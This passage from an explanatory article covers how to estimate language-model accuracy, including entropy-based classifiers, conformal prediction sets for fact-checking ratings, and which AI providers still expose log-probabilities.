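|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 12 | 0.76 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 15 | 0.90 |

These results are better than a user should expect from an arbitrary pair of training sets. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro say they chose this pair in advance because it combines easy and hard questions, but it also turned out to be the best of all 45 pairs. Across all pairs, the median error ranged from 9 points for Phi-3.5-mini to 21 for Qwen3-8B. Training on two hard sets worked much worse than training on an easy one and a hard one, because the classifier saw too few examples of the model succeeding on easy questions. Some models still had large errors when the classifier was trained on nine sets and tested on the tenth, with a median of 18 points for Qwen3-8B and 20 for GPT-OSS-20B.

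The ranking of domains is more reliable than the accuracy estimates, and it hardly needs a classifier. Ranking domains by their average summed entropy, without any training, gave correlations between 0.89 and 0.98 for all nine models.

Predicting a domain's accuracy is also a different task from judging one answer. A classifier that gave every answer its domain's average accuracy would predict that average perfectly but couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones within the domain. *Entropy Sentinel* evaluates its classifier on domain averages, so the low errors don't show that the classifier's probabilities would filter individual answers well in new domains.

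The method is better suited to deciding when to repeat the threshold procedure. If the estimated accuracy on incoming questions drops, someone should mark a new sample. Small drops may go unnoticed, though, because a 10-point change is within the method's typical error for several models. With the acceptance rates of the earlier example, a fall in the model's accuracy from 80% to 70% would lower the accuracy of accepted answers from 92% to 87%.

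### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a mathematical guarantee without assuming that the model's probabilities are calibrated. It returns a set of possible answers instead of accepting or rejecting one. For claims that a fact-checker can rate in six ways, a common version works as follows:

1. Take 99 claims with known ratings that played no part in training the model.
2. Give each claim a non-conformity score, which is high when the model's output fits the true rating badly. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true rating.
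3. For 90% coverage, sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
4. For a new claim, compute the score of each of the six ratings and keep every rating at or below the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.85, the set contains every rating with a probability of at least 0.15. For example, if a model assigns 0.45 to "False", 0.30 to "Mostly False", 0.15 to "Half True" and a total of 0.10 to the other three ratings, the set contains the first three.

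The guarantee holds because, if the new claim comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the cut-off, in which case the set includes the true rating. With $n$ claims and a permitted error rate of $\alpha$, the cut-off is the score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. "Coverage" here means how often the set contains the right answer, not the share of answers that a filter accepts.

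The method assumes that the old and new claims are exchangeable, which means they could swap places without changing the probabilities. A new topic, a new prompt or an updated model can break this assumption. The guarantee is also marginal, meaning that it holds on average over all claims. If the sets contain the truth 98% of the time for the 80% of claims that are easy, but only 58% of the time for the hard 20%, the average is still 90%.

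*Conformal Prediction for Complex Fact-Checking with Large Language Models* (Nechita, 2026) applied the method to more than 10,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated on its six-point scale between 2007 and January 2026. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B chose among the ratings, and Nechita tried three non-conformity scores. When the models could read PolitiFact's article about the claim, the resulting sets of ratings were small enough to help a human fact-checker. Without the article, the sets typically contained both true and false ratings. The guarantee can hold in both cases, but a set that includes both "True" and "False" is almost useless to a reader. The article also explains the fact-checkers' reasoning, so choosing a rating with the article is closer to reading comprehension than to fact-checking.

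The sets could be used as a filter that accepts a claim only if its set has one rating, but those ratings may be right less than 90% of the time. Suppose 900 of 1,000 sets contain the truth, including all 600 sets that have several ratings. Then only 300 of the 400 sets with one rating are right, or 75%. The accuracy of the accepted claims therefore needs to be measured separately on marked answers.

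Numeric answers have no fixed list of options, but the same steps can produce a range, using the absolute error of the model's answer as the score. If the 90th smallest of 99 errors is 4 units, the range for a new answer is that answer plus or minus 4. Dividing each error by its answer's entropy before sorting, then multiplying the cut-off by the new answer's entropy, gives uncertain answers wider ranges. The average guarantee stays the same, and the ranges become more informative if entropy tracks the size of the error.

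### Which services still return the probabilities?

A filter based on token entropy needs log-probabilities, which the strongest commercial models mostly don't provide. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the log-probability settings from any request in which the model reasons. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so they return no log-probabilities. Developers can use the settings with GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna by switching reasoning off.

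Where OpenAI returns log-probabilities, it provides them for at most 20 candidates per token, and sometimes fewer (OpenAI, *Create chat completion*). These log-probabilities cover only the visible message, and developers can obtain the hidden reasoning only in encrypted form (OpenAI, *Create a model response*). Outside developers therefore can't apply Sharma and Chopra's early-stopping rule to these models, because it requires measuring entropy while the model reasons.

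Google has moved in the same direction. It introduced log-probabilities on Vertex AI, its cloud service, in 2025, and its *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* promoted them for uses such as confident classification. Google's *Content generation parameters* still describes a setting for 1 to 20 candidates per token. But J_Kvt asked on Google's forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, and was told that this is intended for all 3.X models. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reported errors from requests that had worked until that day, so a filter that depends on a provider's probabilities can stop working suddenly. The Gemini 4 checklists in Google's migration guide don't mention log-probabilities, so they don't show whether the newest models return them.

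Anthropic lets developers send requests to its Claude models in OpenAI's format, but the Chinese edition of its guide, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the log-probability field as ignored. The English edition, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, says that most unsupported fields produce no error. Software that doesn't check for missing values could therefore run without any entropy scores.

Answer-level entropy can still be computed for all these models, since it needs only the text of several sampled answers. However, developers can no longer freely choose the sampling settings. OpenAI requires them to remove the temperature setting when a model reasons, Google requires the same for Gemini 4, and recent Claude models reject temperatures below 1. Each sample generally needs its own request, and the threshold must be set at whatever temperature the provider uses.

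Anyone who needs token entropy over a whole reasoning trace can run an open-weight model. Programs such as vLLM return log-probabilities for both the reasoning and the answer, and the operator decides how many to keep and when to change the model.
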